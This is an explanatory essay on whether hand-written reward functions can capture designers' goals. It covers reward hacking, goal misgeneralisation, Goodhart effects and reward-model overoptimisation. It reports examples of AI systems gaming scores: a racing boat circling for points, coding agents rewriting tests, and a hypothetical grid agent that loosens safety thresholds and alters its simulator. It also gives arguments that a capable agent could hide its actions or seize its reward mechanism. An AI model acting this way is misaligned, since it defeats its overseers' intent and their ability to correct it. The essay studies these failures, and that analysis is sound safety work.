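# Can humans hand-design a reward-scoring trainer that captures the intended goal?

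## What is a reward-scoring trainer, and what would it mean for one to capture a goal?

Reinforcement learning trains software by scoring its behaviour instead of giving it a list of correct actions. The system acts, a rule gives the outcome a numerical score, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Engineers have used the method for game-playing programs, robots and communication networks. More recently, they have used it to help turn raw language models, which only continue a text, into assistants that answer questions and carry out tasks.

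The trainer consists of the score, the practice situations and the algorithm that makes the adjustments. People design the score by hand when they decide directly what the trainer scores, using code, numerical weights or written criteria. They hope that a system trained on it will do what they had in mind, including the parts they failed to put into words.

### The loop

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains the training loop with a thermostat that learns when to run a heater. The state is the current room temperature, and the possible actions are turning the heater on or off. The policy is the rule that picks an action from the state. It starts out random, so the temperature swings about. The reward function turns a state and an action into a number, in this case 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. After many rounds of acting,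 collecting the reward and adjusting, the policy settles on a sensible rule, such as heating whenever the room is below 70°F. This reward ignores fuel use and wear on the heater. Whoever wrote it either didn't care about those things or forgot them, and the training algorithm cannot distinguish between the two cases.

Training usually aims at more than the next reward. It aims at the return, which is the sum of the rewards over a whole course of behaviour, often with later ones counting for less:

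G = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count towards the return. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) illustrates the difference between immediate reward and return with a drone that serves a dense cluster of network users while its battery runs low. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each minute above the users earns 5 points and the battery has two minutes left. Staying put earns 5, 5, 0, 0 over the next four minutes, and recharging first earns 0, 5, 5, 5. With γ = 0.9, staying has a return of 5 + 4.5 = 9.5 and recharging has a return of 4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645, or about 12.2, so training favours recharging. With γ = 0.5, the returns are 7.5 and about 4.4, so training favours staying until the battery is flat. An engineer picks γ, so it is part of the design.

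The setup is usually simpler for language models. As Lambert describes it, the state is a prompt, the action is the entire answer, and each answer gets a single score with no discounting, so return and reward are the same. The trainer samples several answers to a question, scores them, shifts the model towards the ones that scored well, and repeats. Models that use tools over many steps are more like the drone, because they act for a long time and typically get one score at the end.

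### A boat that never finished the race

The standard example of a score that fails to match the intended goal comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent the company trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most players take the goal to be finishing quickly, ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that this score would reflect the informal goal of finishing.

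The trained agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats, went the wrong way and never finished the race. On average, it scored about 20 percent higher than human players.

The OpenAI researchers used the score that came with the game instead of writing their own. That was also a design decision, though probably a less examined one than writing a score from scratch would have been. The result is usually called reward hacking, which means behaviour that earns a high reward while defeating the intended goal. The boat was a small program in a toy setting, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the same pattern in current systems, from padded answers to coding agents that rewrite the tests meant to check them.

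### What people write when they write a score

The oldest form of reward-scoring trainer is a few lines of code. In CartPole, a classic exercise in which a cart must keep a pole upright, the program gives 1 point for every step that the pole stays within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart stays on its track. People choose what to measure, where to set the thresholds and when an attempt ends.

Most real tasks involve more than one thing worth measuring, so designers multiply each measured feature by a weight and add up the results. Current reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, often train on a score of this kind. Lambert lists the extras that developers commonly add to the reward for a correct answer: a small bonus for putting the working in the expected format, another for not switching languages midway, and a penalty for excessive length. With each addition,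 designers have to decide how much it should count relative to the rest, such as how much a lapse into another language matters compared with a wrong answer. They can experiment with the weights, but they still have to choose which trade-offs to accept.

A verifier is a program that checks answers. If a model is asked for the sum of all primes below 20, it gets a reward of 1 if the program finds 77 in the answer box and 0 otherwise. For code, the verifier is often a set of unit tests, which run the submitted program on inputs with known outputs. In Lambert's example, the tests check a Fibonacci function on the inputs 0, 1 and 10, so a function that merely stored those three answers would pass. People still have to choose the tests and decide whether passing half of them earns half the reward or none. They also choose the practice problems, and many teams keep only those that the starting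 model solves between 20 and 80 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues point out that a verifier that checks only the final answer gives a lucky guess with invented reasoning the same reward as a valid derivation.

When no program can check an answer, designers use rubrics, which are lists of written criteria that a second language model applies. One of Lambert's example rubrics grades answers to a request for five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit. It treats "exactly five" and "each from a different culture and period" as hard rules, and clear organisation and engaging language as softer principles. The score is a weighted combination of the criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) shows that a verifier is the special case with one criterion and a weight of one. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), some researchers also use rubrics alongside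 verifiers in mathematics training, to penalise spurious reasoning steps that a right-or-wrong check would accept.

Teams now often have a language model write the rubric for each prompt, so people make their choices in the instructions for writing rubrics rather than in the rubrics themselves. One such template for science questions asks for 7 to 20 items, with weights of 1 to 5 for things a good answer contains and −1 or −2 for common pitfalls. People set these limits on how much a fact or a pitfall can count before anyone had read an answer, and the limits apply to every science question in the training set.

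The last form sits at the edge of hand design. A reward model is a neural network that developers fit to human judgments, typically by showing people two answers and asking which is better. The standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, ties scores to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the model predicts that people will prefer A about 73 percent of the time, and a two-point lead raises that to about 88 percent. Only the differences between scores matter, since adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. The network learns from the comparisons how much clarity counts against accuracy, so nobody specifies it by hand. Reward models have failures of their own, and the trainer still depends on human choices. People decide which answers to compare, who compares them and under what instructions. They also usually set a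 penalty for letting the trained model drift too far from the starting model, a sign that developers do not trust the learned score everywhere.

### Three strengths of "captures the goal"

To judge whether any of these scores captures a goal, it helps to treat a reward function as a ranking of policies. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) takes this approach. A reward function ranks all policies by their expected return. The intended goal also ranks them, at least in principle, and the two rankings may disagree. Wang and colleagues likewise define reward misspecification as a failure to preserve the ranking that the true objective implies. There are at least three answers to how closely the rankings must agree for a reward function to capture the goal.

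The most modest sense of capturing a goal is *tested agreement*, which means that the designers prefer the higher-scoring behaviour in the situations they have tried. The boat-racing score might well have passed this check on ordinary human play.

*General agreement* requires the same thing in every situation the system could meet. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives an example that separates the two. A reward for moving a box across a room works well enough in an empty room. If a vase of water is in the path, the same reward scores smashing the vase higher than walking round it, because smashing it is quicker. The designers could add a penalty for breaking vases, but it wouldn't cover the many other things the system could break.

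A reward has a *safe optimum* if the highest-scoring behaviour that any amount of searching could find is still something the designers want. Amodei and colleagues imagine an office-cleaning robot rewarded for an environment free of messes. Among the things a mediocre robot does, less visible mess does mean a cleaner office. But the highest score goes to a robot that has disabled its own vision and so finds no mess at all. More capable training makes this kind of failure more likely, because a weak search would not find the trick.

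These three conditions are not simply ordered by strength. General agreement across every conceivable behaviour would guarantee a safe optimum, but in practice designers can only hope for agreement about behaviours they can picture, so they need to check the optimum separately. A small example from Skalse and colleagues shows that the optimum can also be safe without general agreement. A robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, whose true values are 1, 1.5 and 3. The designers simplify and reward each room with 1 point. Cleaning all three rooms is the best policy under both sets of numbers, so the optimum is safe. But the simplified score ranks attic plus bedroom (2 points) above the kitchen alone (1 point), while their true values are 2.5 and 3. If the robot has time for only one of those two options, it picks the wrong one. If the kitchen had been worth 2 instead of 3, the simplification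 would have done no harm. Whether a simplified score is safe can therefore depend on the values the designers were trying to avoid spelling out.

Skalse and colleagues call a pair of reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. They prove that if policies may include any random mixture of actions, the only unhackable pairs are those that rank all policies identically and those in which one reward function is constant and so ranks nothing. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that this standard is "clearly too restrictive" to define a good proxy. The objection seems right in practice, since plenty of imperfect scores produce useful systems, and Skalse and colleagues allow that a hackable score may be safe under limited optimisation. Still, the result shows how little a designer can infer from a score that looks roughly right.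 A benchmark run or a careful reading of the code is evidence of tested agreement, but the other two need a further argument.

### Two gaps

Even a score that captured the goal in all three senses would not guarantee a system that pursues it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) separates two problems. Outer alignment is closing the gap between the designers' intended goal and the training objective, while inner alignment is closing the gap between that objective and whatever the trained model comes to pursue.

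Hubinger and colleagues illustrate an inner gap with a maze. The reward is 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, which is exactly what the designers want, but every door in the training mazes happens to be red. A system that has learned to seek doors therefore earns the same reward in training as one that has learned to seek red things. In mazes with blue doors and red objects, the second system heads for the objects. Hubinger and colleagues define inner alignment for models that search internally for ways to meet an objective of their own, and how many models do this is debated. A model can make the mistake about doors without such a search. The broader term is goal misgeneralisation, in which a model does well under a correct reward and then pursues something else in new situations.

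When the score can still be run, applying it to the bad behaviour often shows which of the two gaps is responsible. The circling boat scores very well, so the fault lies between goal and score, whereas the maze-runner standing beside a red object scores zero, which places the fault between score and model. Wang and colleagues list goal misgeneralisation among the "synonymous or closely related" names for reward hacking. That is understandable, since both end with a system competently doing the wrong thing, but they need different remedies.

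An outer gap can arise even when everyone understands the goal. Amodei and colleagues put in a separate category the cases where designers could judge each action correctly but can't do so often enough. In their example, a cleaning robot should throw away stray candy wrappers but keep stray phones. Asking people whether they have lost anything would settle the doubtful cases, but the robot can't ask about every object, so most of its training has to rely on a substitute signal that is easier to get.

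Hand design bears on both gaps, through the score for the boat and the training mazes for the maze. The boat needs a better score. Rewriting the maze's reward would achieve nothing, because it was already right; the designers need training mazes with doors of other colours. They also chose the original mazes, and so taught the lesson about red without noticing.

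## Why might the human-written score be the bottleneck for alignment?

Designers can go wrong in the score or in the practice situations. Several researchers think that the score is where alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) will get stuck. If they are right, better learning algorithms and more computing power won't help until people write better scores, and may even make matters worse. Different writers supply different parts of the argument, which needs about five premises:

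1. Training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well.
2. The score is where the designers' goal enters the system.
3. People design the score.
4. People design it unreliably.
5. Stronger optimisers exploit smaller errors.

A stronger optimiser here means a training process or trained system that is better at finding high-scoring behaviour. If all five premises hold, an error too small to matter in a weak system will matter in a strong one. Designers then have to make the score more accurate as optimisers get stronger, whether or not they have become better at doing so.

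### What supports the premises

Few people dispute that training strengthens high-scoring behaviour, which is close to a description of the algorithm. But this alone doesn't let us predict what the system will do in situations unlike those in its training.

The claim that the goal enters through the score is strongest for systems that start training with no prior learning. Before training, DeepMind's board-game program AlphaZero had no tendency to win or lose, and the reward supplied all the direction. A language model learns to imitate human writing, including its aims and manners, before it receives any score, so the score is only one way it can acquire a goal.

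Most useful tasks don't come with a score, so people have to design one. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) contrasts games with tasks like answering emails or running a business. Atari games come with points and board games have a clear winner, but someone has to decide what counts as a good email reply or a well-run business.

Human-written rewards can be unreliable. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes how designers write a reward that works in the training scenarios they thought of but may fail on something new, such as an unfamiliar type of terrain. Experts make such mistakes too. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) examined the rewards in 19 publications on self-driving cars and found near-universal flaws.

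Theory supports the premise about stronger optimisers in the extreme case. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the computer storing a general agent's rewards is part of the world the agent can act on. Under mild assumptions, the policy with the highest long-term expected reward takes over the reward mechanism and collects the maximum reward all the time. No real training run reaches the optimal policy, so designers can't use the result to judge how soon they should worry.

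The premises that people design scores unreliably and that stronger optimisers exploit small errors are plainly empirical. The first is tested in the later section on how well experts write reward functions, and the second in the sections on how a scoring mistake spreads and on frontier language models. Whether people must keep designing the score is also partly empirical, since it depends on how well learned rewards and automated tools perform, which have their own sections. The premise that the goal enters through the score is more conceptual, and is discussed in the section on whether a score has to express the goal.

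### From Wiener to Dewey

The worry is much older than current AI. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people who use a machine they cannot effectively interfere with need to make certain that the purpose they give it is the one they actually want. An essay published by BBVA OpenMind quotes the warning and criticizes AI, economics, statistics and control theory for studying how to achieve objectives while assuming that the objectives come from somewhere else. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares applies the worry to a superintelligent machine, which would act as programmed even where the program fits its makers' intentions poorly.

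Dewey (2014) argues in *Reinforcement Learning and the Reward Engineering Principle* that as systems trained by reinforcement learning become more general and autonomous, designing their rewards becomes more important and more difficult.

The score does seem to matter more when a system is autonomous, because people correct the system less while it works. There is also a good case that designing the score gets harder as systems become more general, since a single score has to rank behaviour in more kinds of situation. But a more general system may also be better at understanding what people mean, and designers can use that understanding in the score, as they do when a language model grades answers against a rubric. The difficulty could therefore rise more slowly than the principle suggests, or even fall for some tasks.

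### Would a smarter judge be enough?

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano took the term "reward engineering" from Dewey. His early note *Reward engineering* uses it for methods that replace an objective that is hard to optimise with a more convenient proxy. The note gives two reasons to work on these methods. First, people will want AI systems to pursue objectives that humans can judge only slowly and expensively, so training will need proxies for those judgments. Second, the work should stay useful even if AI techniques change.

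In 2016 Christiano posed a sharper version, the reward engineering problem. An agent acts, and an evaluation turns a record of what it did into a reward between 0 and 1, which training maximises. The designers can consult an overseer as often as they like, and the overseer is smarter than the agent and makes good decisions. The problem is how to compute the reward so that the agent's best strategy is to make good decisions too.

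Having a smarter overseer is a large assumption, particularly for systems that outperform people. Christiano hoped to build one by having a person work with many copies of an earlier, weaker system. But the problem is instructive because it stays hard even with such an overseer. Christiano considered three approaches and found a weakness in each.

With direct supervision, the overseer grades what the agent did. Suppose the task is to draw an original picture, and the agent copies an existing one with a few changes. The agent only had to look at one picture, but the overseer might have to check every existing picture to catch the copying. Even a more intelligent overseer would have this problem, because it lacks information about how the agent produced the drawing. Designers could show the overseer what the agent looked at, but that fails if the agent memorised the picture during training.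 They could also train the agent to explain itself, but a frank explanation will sometimes lower its grade, so training it to explain itself frankly conflicts with training it to get high grades.

Imitation trains the agent to behave like the overseer instead of grading the quality of its work. Christiano's example is stacking blocks into a tower. The overseer stacks quickly, and 99 percent of its towers stay up. The agent is clumsier, and all its towers fall if it works at that speed. It should stack slowly, but the overseer never does, so it has no example to copy. It is more likely to stack fast and fail, which at least resembles the 1 percent of the overseer's towers that fall. A common way to train an imitator is to reward it for fooling a program that tries to tell its work from the overseer's. The problem with copied pictures then returns, because that program can't easily spot a copy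 either.

The last approach is to infer what the overseer is trying to achieve and use that as the reward. But an overseer who always builds perfect towers gives no evidence about how to trade height against stability when the agent can't have both. And if the inferred goal becomes a function that scores the agent's behaviour, that function is a direct supervisor with the same blind spots.

Christiano was still optimistic about making progress, but he doubted that anyone could train robustly beneficial reinforcement learning agents without solving the problem. The example of the copied picture matters most for the wider argument because it suggests that people may design unreliable scores even when they know exactly what they want, since the system being scored has information about its own behaviour that they lack.

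### Byrnes's call for a field

Steven Byrnes, who works on the alignment of brain-like AI, thinks that researchers have put their effort in the wrong place. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025) starts by pointing out that the reward takes up few lines of code, but much depends on them. AlphaZero gets better and better at winning Reversi when its reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but swapping the two signs makes it superhuman at losing, which is effectively a different game.

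The example shows how strongly the reward shapes what a program learns, but it doesn't show that rewards are hard to write, since anyone would notice a Reversi program that loses on purpose. The harder cases are rewards that look right but aren't, such as a penalty for lying that in practice penalises only the lies that are caught.

Byrnes guesses that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. Knox and colleagues checked the standard text, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, and found four paragraphs on designing a reward for a task with no known measure of performance. That is strikingly little, given that the reward defines the problem. It is better evidence that reward design is neglected than that it is hard, because textbook authors might also skip a topic they think is easy or too specific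 to each task.

Researchers already study rewards. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2024) surveys the literature on designing and shaping them, and a commenter on Byrnes's post asked how his proposed field would relate to existing research on inferring rewards from people. But much of the literature on shaping is about extra rewards that make a task easier to learn, while Byrnes wants to know which reward function, if any, would produce a powerful agent that cares about human welfare for its own sake.

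Byrnes's main evidence that such a reward function exists is the human brain. On this account, the brain's reward function consists of innate drives, including pain, hunger, and social instincts that lead people, at least sometimes, to compassion and respect for norms. *Reward Function Design*, a companion post, calls these instincts an apparent existence proof. Byrnes accepts that neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain uses reinforcement learning, though much of that disagreement comes from how broadly they define the term. Even if the brain does use reinforcement learning, evolution produced these drives through a very long search, so the example gives little reason to think people can write something similar by hand.

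Byrnes also criticises an AI architecture proposed by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, which includes a module called Intrinsic Cost. The environment usually feeds the reward to the agent, as a passage quoted in *LeCun says making a utility function is intractable* explains, but LeCun's module puts the equivalent inside the agent, where it plays a role loosely like that of innate drives. LeCun expects the design to produce AI that people can steer, and even AI with empathy. Byrnes replies that this depends on what the designers put in the module, and that this problem is unsolved. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (H-JEPA is another name for the architecture) proposes changes that might address Byrnes's objections.

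### The dispute over the "Era of Experience"

Byrnes's longest criticism concerns David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Sutton, the textbook's co-author. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predict that agents will reach superhuman ability by learning mostly from their own experience instead of human data. Silver's reason, as Physics World reported from a talk in Heidelberg, is that giving a system what people already know doesn't show how it can learn to solve problems for itself.

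Such agents need a source of reward, and Silver and Sutton suggest using measurable quantities in the world, such as profit, exam results, energy consumption and health metrics, which they call grounded signals. They accept that maximising a single signal wouldn't give people an AI they could steer, so they propose a neural network that chooses and combines signals according to the user's goal. It might use heart rate, sleep and steps taken for "improve my fitness", and exam results for learning Spanish. Users would also report how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust the reward in response, so a small amount of human feedback could direct a large amount of learning.

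The proposal is attractive because nobody has to write the final reward in advance, and users can correct it when it goes wrong. On a podcast, Silver discussed the thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips covers the world with them. Silver suggested that a system that responded to human distress would change course once the paperclips began to upset people, but added that this was not a finished answer and that an enormous amount of research remained. The essay presents the idea as a sketch, and Crouse (2025), in *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, describes the essay as an excerpt from a forthcoming book, so it would be unfair to expect a full specification.

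Byrnes's *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) argues that the sketch can't become a safe design without a new idea. An agent rewarded for steps counted by a wearable tracker could score well by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker. If the reward depends on signs of happiness or distress, the agent could force people to give the right signs. Byrnes argues that the adjustable network doesn't help because it only chooses among possible rewards. If every way of weighting a hundred signals is dangerous, choosing the weights cleverly won't make the agent safe. Byrnes admits that this argument rests on one reading of a vague passage.

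A user would probably notice the paint shaker and correct the problem, and Byrnes agrees that engineers now work this way. They train an agent, watch it, change the reward or the environment when it misbehaves, and try again. Byrnes expects this routine to keep working and making money for quite a while. It stops working once an agent can plan well enough to foresee the correction and prevent it, for example by hiding what it is doing. Restricting agents to short-term goals might avoid this, but it would give up the long-range planning that Silver and Sutton want.

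The two sides disagree mainly about whether feedback will still work when it is most needed. Silver's paperclip example assumes that people become unhappy while they can still change the system, whereas Byrnes assumes the agent has already planned around them. Byrnes seems right that nothing in the sketch rules out the second case. Byrnes's claim that every available reward is dangerous is less well supported. The support consists of examples and an offer to find the loophole in any reward someone writes down, which is a good way to find flaws but can't show that all of them would survive years of correction.

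### Other candidates for the bottleneck

Some researchers think the main difficulty is what a model learns from its score. Byrnes counts this as a separate unsolved problem and illustrates it with addictive drugs. Many people refuse to try one because they don't want to become addicted. Their brain's reward system would register the drug as good, but they have learned from the rest of life to judge that taking it is a bad plan, and they act on that judgment. Some people with an addiction even take medicines such as naltrexone, which in effect edit their own reward function. This is admirable in a person, but an engineer who had written a correct reward function would have a problem if the agent edited it. The AI researcher Alex Turner goes further and argues that a score doesn't need to express the goal at all.

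Another view is that the limit is people's ability to judge results. One commenter on Byrnes's post suggested that reward hacking would hold back AI capabilities as well as alignment, because training that rewards papers that look good and code that seems to work would produce bad papers and broken code. Companies would then have to fix the problem to make progress. The commenter argued that AlphaZero avoided this because a board game is easy to score without loopholes.

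Byrnes answered with the example of a reward button. The owner asks an AI to earn a billion dollars, and presses the button only after the money has sat in the bank long enough for thorough checks. The owner doesn't need a clever metric or need to understand the AI's methods, much as people can tell that an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one. This works only if the AI can learn from rare rewards, which Byrnes expects of any future system that matches human general intelligence. It also stops working once the AI can seize the button.

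The button is much less useful for alignment research, because bad arguments about alignment often convince people, as the field's long-running disagreements show. The commenter was more hopeful, arguing that checking a solution is usually much easier than finding one. If that's right, reliable judging could make up for much unreliable design. But if Byrnes is right, companies could have excellent scores for making money and poor ones for safety, and they would see little sign of the problem in their profits.

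A more social explanation is that the people building these systems don't try hard enough. Byrnes thinks Silver and Sutton could easily have spotted their proposal's flaws, which alignment researchers already knew about in 2011. He also thinks Silver has put far less effort into rewards than went into AlphaGo. Another commenter doubted that AI companies learn from their failures at all, since they keep releasing systems that are predictably unsafe. Byrnes adds that even a sound plan could fail if companies ignored it or raced each other to cut corners.

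A few paragraphs in one essay are weak evidence about how hard anyone is trying. But unlike the other explanations, this one predicts that experts who take their time and have no commercial pressure should write rewards that work as intended. If they still fail, the cause is more fundamental than incentives.

### Does the argument apply to language models?

Byrnes's argument concerns agents that get nearly all their behaviour from reinforcement learning, which Byrnes expects the field to return to. An obvious objection is that language models get most of their behaviour from predicting human text, and Byrnes agrees that this difference matters. A model trained to predict the next word in people's writing learns to produce similar writing without any reward, and so it picks up ordinary human tendencies. Byrnes therefore treats the friendliness of current models as some evidence that they are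 fairly benign, but would not say the same of a pure reinforcement learning agent that behaved just as well.

One commenter on *We need a field of Reward Function Design* said that its call for a field applies to language models too. Companies write specifications or constitutions for their models, a second model interprets the document, and that model's judgments become the training signal. This process is a reward function, and a more complicated one than AlphaZero's. In the commenter's account, learning from text gives a model a wide range of possible behaviour, and reinforcement learning then selects which of that behaviour people see. Yet most alignment research on these models studies the results of the few reward schemes that companies have tried, and very little of it tries different rewards to see how the resulting models differ.

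In an earlier exchange, Byrnes had described the reinforcement learning in language models as "just a bit" added on top. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much of a model's behaviour comes from its score. Developers can change that amount by choosing how much reinforcement learning to do. Byrnes observed in 2025 that a small but growing share of language models' ability came from training on task performance, and that a small but growing amount of ruthless behaviour had come with it. If both trends continue, the objection will apply to language models less and less.

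## How does a mistake in the score reach the model and then the world?

A mistake in a score has no effect until training uses the score. To reach the world, the mistake must then change what an update strengthens, enough updates must push the same way to leave a habit in the finished model, and people must use that model. At each step, the mistake can grow or shrink, and different people have a chance to notice it.

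*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical utility company that uses a coding agent to maintain the software that runs an electricity grid. The agent's score depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages on this grid are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. Loosening the thresholds lowers the outage count but makes a catastrophic blackout more likely.

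### From the score to an update

Suppose the agent practises on a simulated grid, and one of its attempts happens to loosen a threshold slightly. The simulated grid has fewer outages, the attempt scores above the others, and the update makes similar edits more likely. An attempt that prevented outages by balancing the load better might get the same score. Wang and colleagues describe this as compression, in which a score gives the same number to behaviour of very different worth and the training algorithm receives only that number.

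Training can strengthen only behavior the model tries, so even a serious loophole in the score has no effect until an attempt exploits it. The mistake therefore matters more when the model makes more attempts or is better at finding unusual ones. It matters less when another part of the score counteracts it, such as a penalty for touching safety settings. People who read individual high-scoring attempts are best placed to catch the mistake at this point, because on a chart of average reward, training will appear to be going well.

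### From updates to a habit

A single update changes the model very little, but the same rule scores the next attempt, and the one after that. We can write the score of an attempt as

score = goal + b + noise

where b is the mistake that the rule makes about that kind of behaviour, and the noise is whatever varies from one attempt to the next. Over N attempts, the average noise shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, but the average of b is still b. If the noise is typically 1 point and b is 0.1, nobody could see b in a single attempt. After 10,000 attempts the average noise is about 0.01, a tenth of the mistake it used to hide. Longer training makes the model respond more precisely to the score, including the part that is wrong.

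Random mistakes do less harm than consistent ones because they mostly cancel out. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained small reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons between answers, with a much larger reward model standing in for the human judge. In one version they made the judge's choices partly random, which changed about a third of the labels. The improvement that the small models could support still grew with the data along the same kind of curve, although the curve fitted the results slightly less closely. If a third of the labels had been wrong in the same direction, say by favouring the longer answer, more data would have strengthened that preference in the reward models.

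Developers can weaken a bad habit by stopping training sooner or by penalising drift from the starting model. Evaluators can find it after training if they test the model with something other than its score. In the grid example, this check also fails because the agent modifies the simulator so that its code keeps passing the tests.

### From one model to the world

If a company deploys one model to tune a thousand grids, every copy will tend to loosen the thresholds under the same conditions, whereas a thousand engineers would each make different mistakes. The average number of failures need not be higher, but the failures are much more likely to happen at the same time. Uniformity also makes repair easier, because one fix can correct every copy once someone understands the fault.

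Deployment can also enlarge a mistake by changing the conditions under which the score was accurate. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, simulated a recommendation system whose users gradually come to prefer whatever they have already seen. The pre-deployment test correctly represented users' underlying taste but underestimated this habit-forming effect. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, test results and real satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8, yet the version that did best in the test, with a score of 61,099, had a real score of 986. The best available version had a real score of 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't treat such a simple simulation as compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows that a test on fixed data can miss an error that arises only once the algorithm starts changing its users.

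The grid's operators should be well placed to notice the loosened thresholds, but they are most likely to watch the number of outages, which has fallen. They would need to watch something the score left out, such as how close the equipment runs to its limits.

### What selection does to an error

Very roughly, training picks high-scoring behaviour from a large range of possibilities. In the simplest model, it picks one behaviour from a set of candidates, say 100 whose true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the designers could pick the candidate with the highest true value, that value would average about 2.51.

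Now suppose they see only a proxy, equal to the true value plus an independent normal error with the same spread. "Independent" means that the size of the error is unrelated to the true value; a given behaviour still gets the same error every time. The winner's proxy score averages 2.51 × √2, or about 3.55. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for how much of this is real. When both averages are zero, it is

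expected true value = proxy score × Var(goal) / (Var(goal) + Var(error))

With equal variances, the winner's expected true value is only half its score, or about 1.77. That is about 30 percent less than the designers could have had. They still do better by selecting more strictly for high scores, because the expected true value always rises with the proxy score.

That changes if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme errors are rare but far more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose the score is exactly right for 999 candidates in 1,000, and the other has a loophole that adds a huge amount to its score. These amounts vary so widely that the candidate with the biggest loophole always scores highest, whatever its true value. The table shows the top scorer's expected true value as the number of candidates grows. The figures are calculated for illustration, not measured.

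| Candidates | Picking by the goal | Proxy with normal error | Proxy with rare loopholes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

The score with loopholes looks like the better of the two proxies with 100 candidates, but it is no better than picking at random with 10,000. A designer who compared the two scores in a small trial would therefore choose the wrong one. The last column also shows that if the search becomes ten times as large, repairs must make loopholes about ten times rarer to keep the chance of picking one the same.

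El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove more general versions of this in their study of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. If the goal has an upper limit and the error has an exponential tail, the true value rises and then levels off, so further optimisation doesn't help or hurt. If the error follows a power law, which has a heavier tail, the true value rises and then falls back to where it would be without selection. In that case, even a proxy with a correlation of 0.99 can become counterproductive once designers keep less than about the top 14 percent. They also construct a case where the error's tail is heaviest where the true value is worst. Selection then makes the outcome worse without limit, even though the error averages zero at every level of the goal.

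A penalty for drifting from the starting model may not help. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that when errors in the score are heavy-tailed, a model can earn an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to its starting behaviour and adding almost no real value. Such a model behaves normally nearly all the time but very occasionally produces an output with an enormous score.

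Many hand-written scores avoid this problem because they have a maximum. A verifier that gives only 0 or 1 can't give a cheat more than 1. What training reinforces then depends on how often the model finds honest solutions and how often it finds cheats. Suppose a hard problem yields an honest solution once in 10,000 attempts and a cheat that passes the tests once in 1,000. About 91 percent of the rewarded attempts will be cheats, so training will mostly strengthen cheating. On an easy problem, where honest solutions are common, the same verifier might do no noticeable harm.

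### What happens with real reward models

The normal-error formula can't produce a fall in true value, but Gao and colleagues observed one. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and optimised language models against the smaller ones. The true score rose and then fell. When they optimised by sampling many answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score, the true score closely followed

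R = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original. The constants α and β describe the initial benefit and the growing damage. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the benefit is gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using up to 1,000 samples per question, then tested it with up to 60,000.

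One result from the same experiments complicates the idea that stronger systems exploit smaller errors. The true score of a language model with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point as that of a model with 1.2 billion, and the gap between proxy and true scores was also nearly the same. Searching harder caused the damage, and using a bigger model didn't add to it. But both models are very weak by current standards and couldn't plan how to get around a test.

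Kwa and colleagues found no clear signs of heavy tails, an obvious possible cause of the fall, in two public reward models. They examined scores for tens of thousands of random or generated texts and also searched for texts with unusually high scores. They suspect instead that errors are related to quality. Suppose a score is exact for very good and very bad answers but erratic for mediocre ones, with errors that have a standard deviation of 2. To score 10, a very good answer would have to be ten standard deviations above average in quality. A mediocre answer would need an error of only about five standard deviations, which is still very rare but vastly more likely. Picking the highest scores would therefore mostly pick mediocre answers, even though the errors have no heavy tails and average zero at every level of quality.

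This makes the reassuring cases harder to rely on. Designers would need to know how extreme the errors get and where they fall, and they can't learn either from a good average match between score and goal.

### Can any imperfect score be completely safe?

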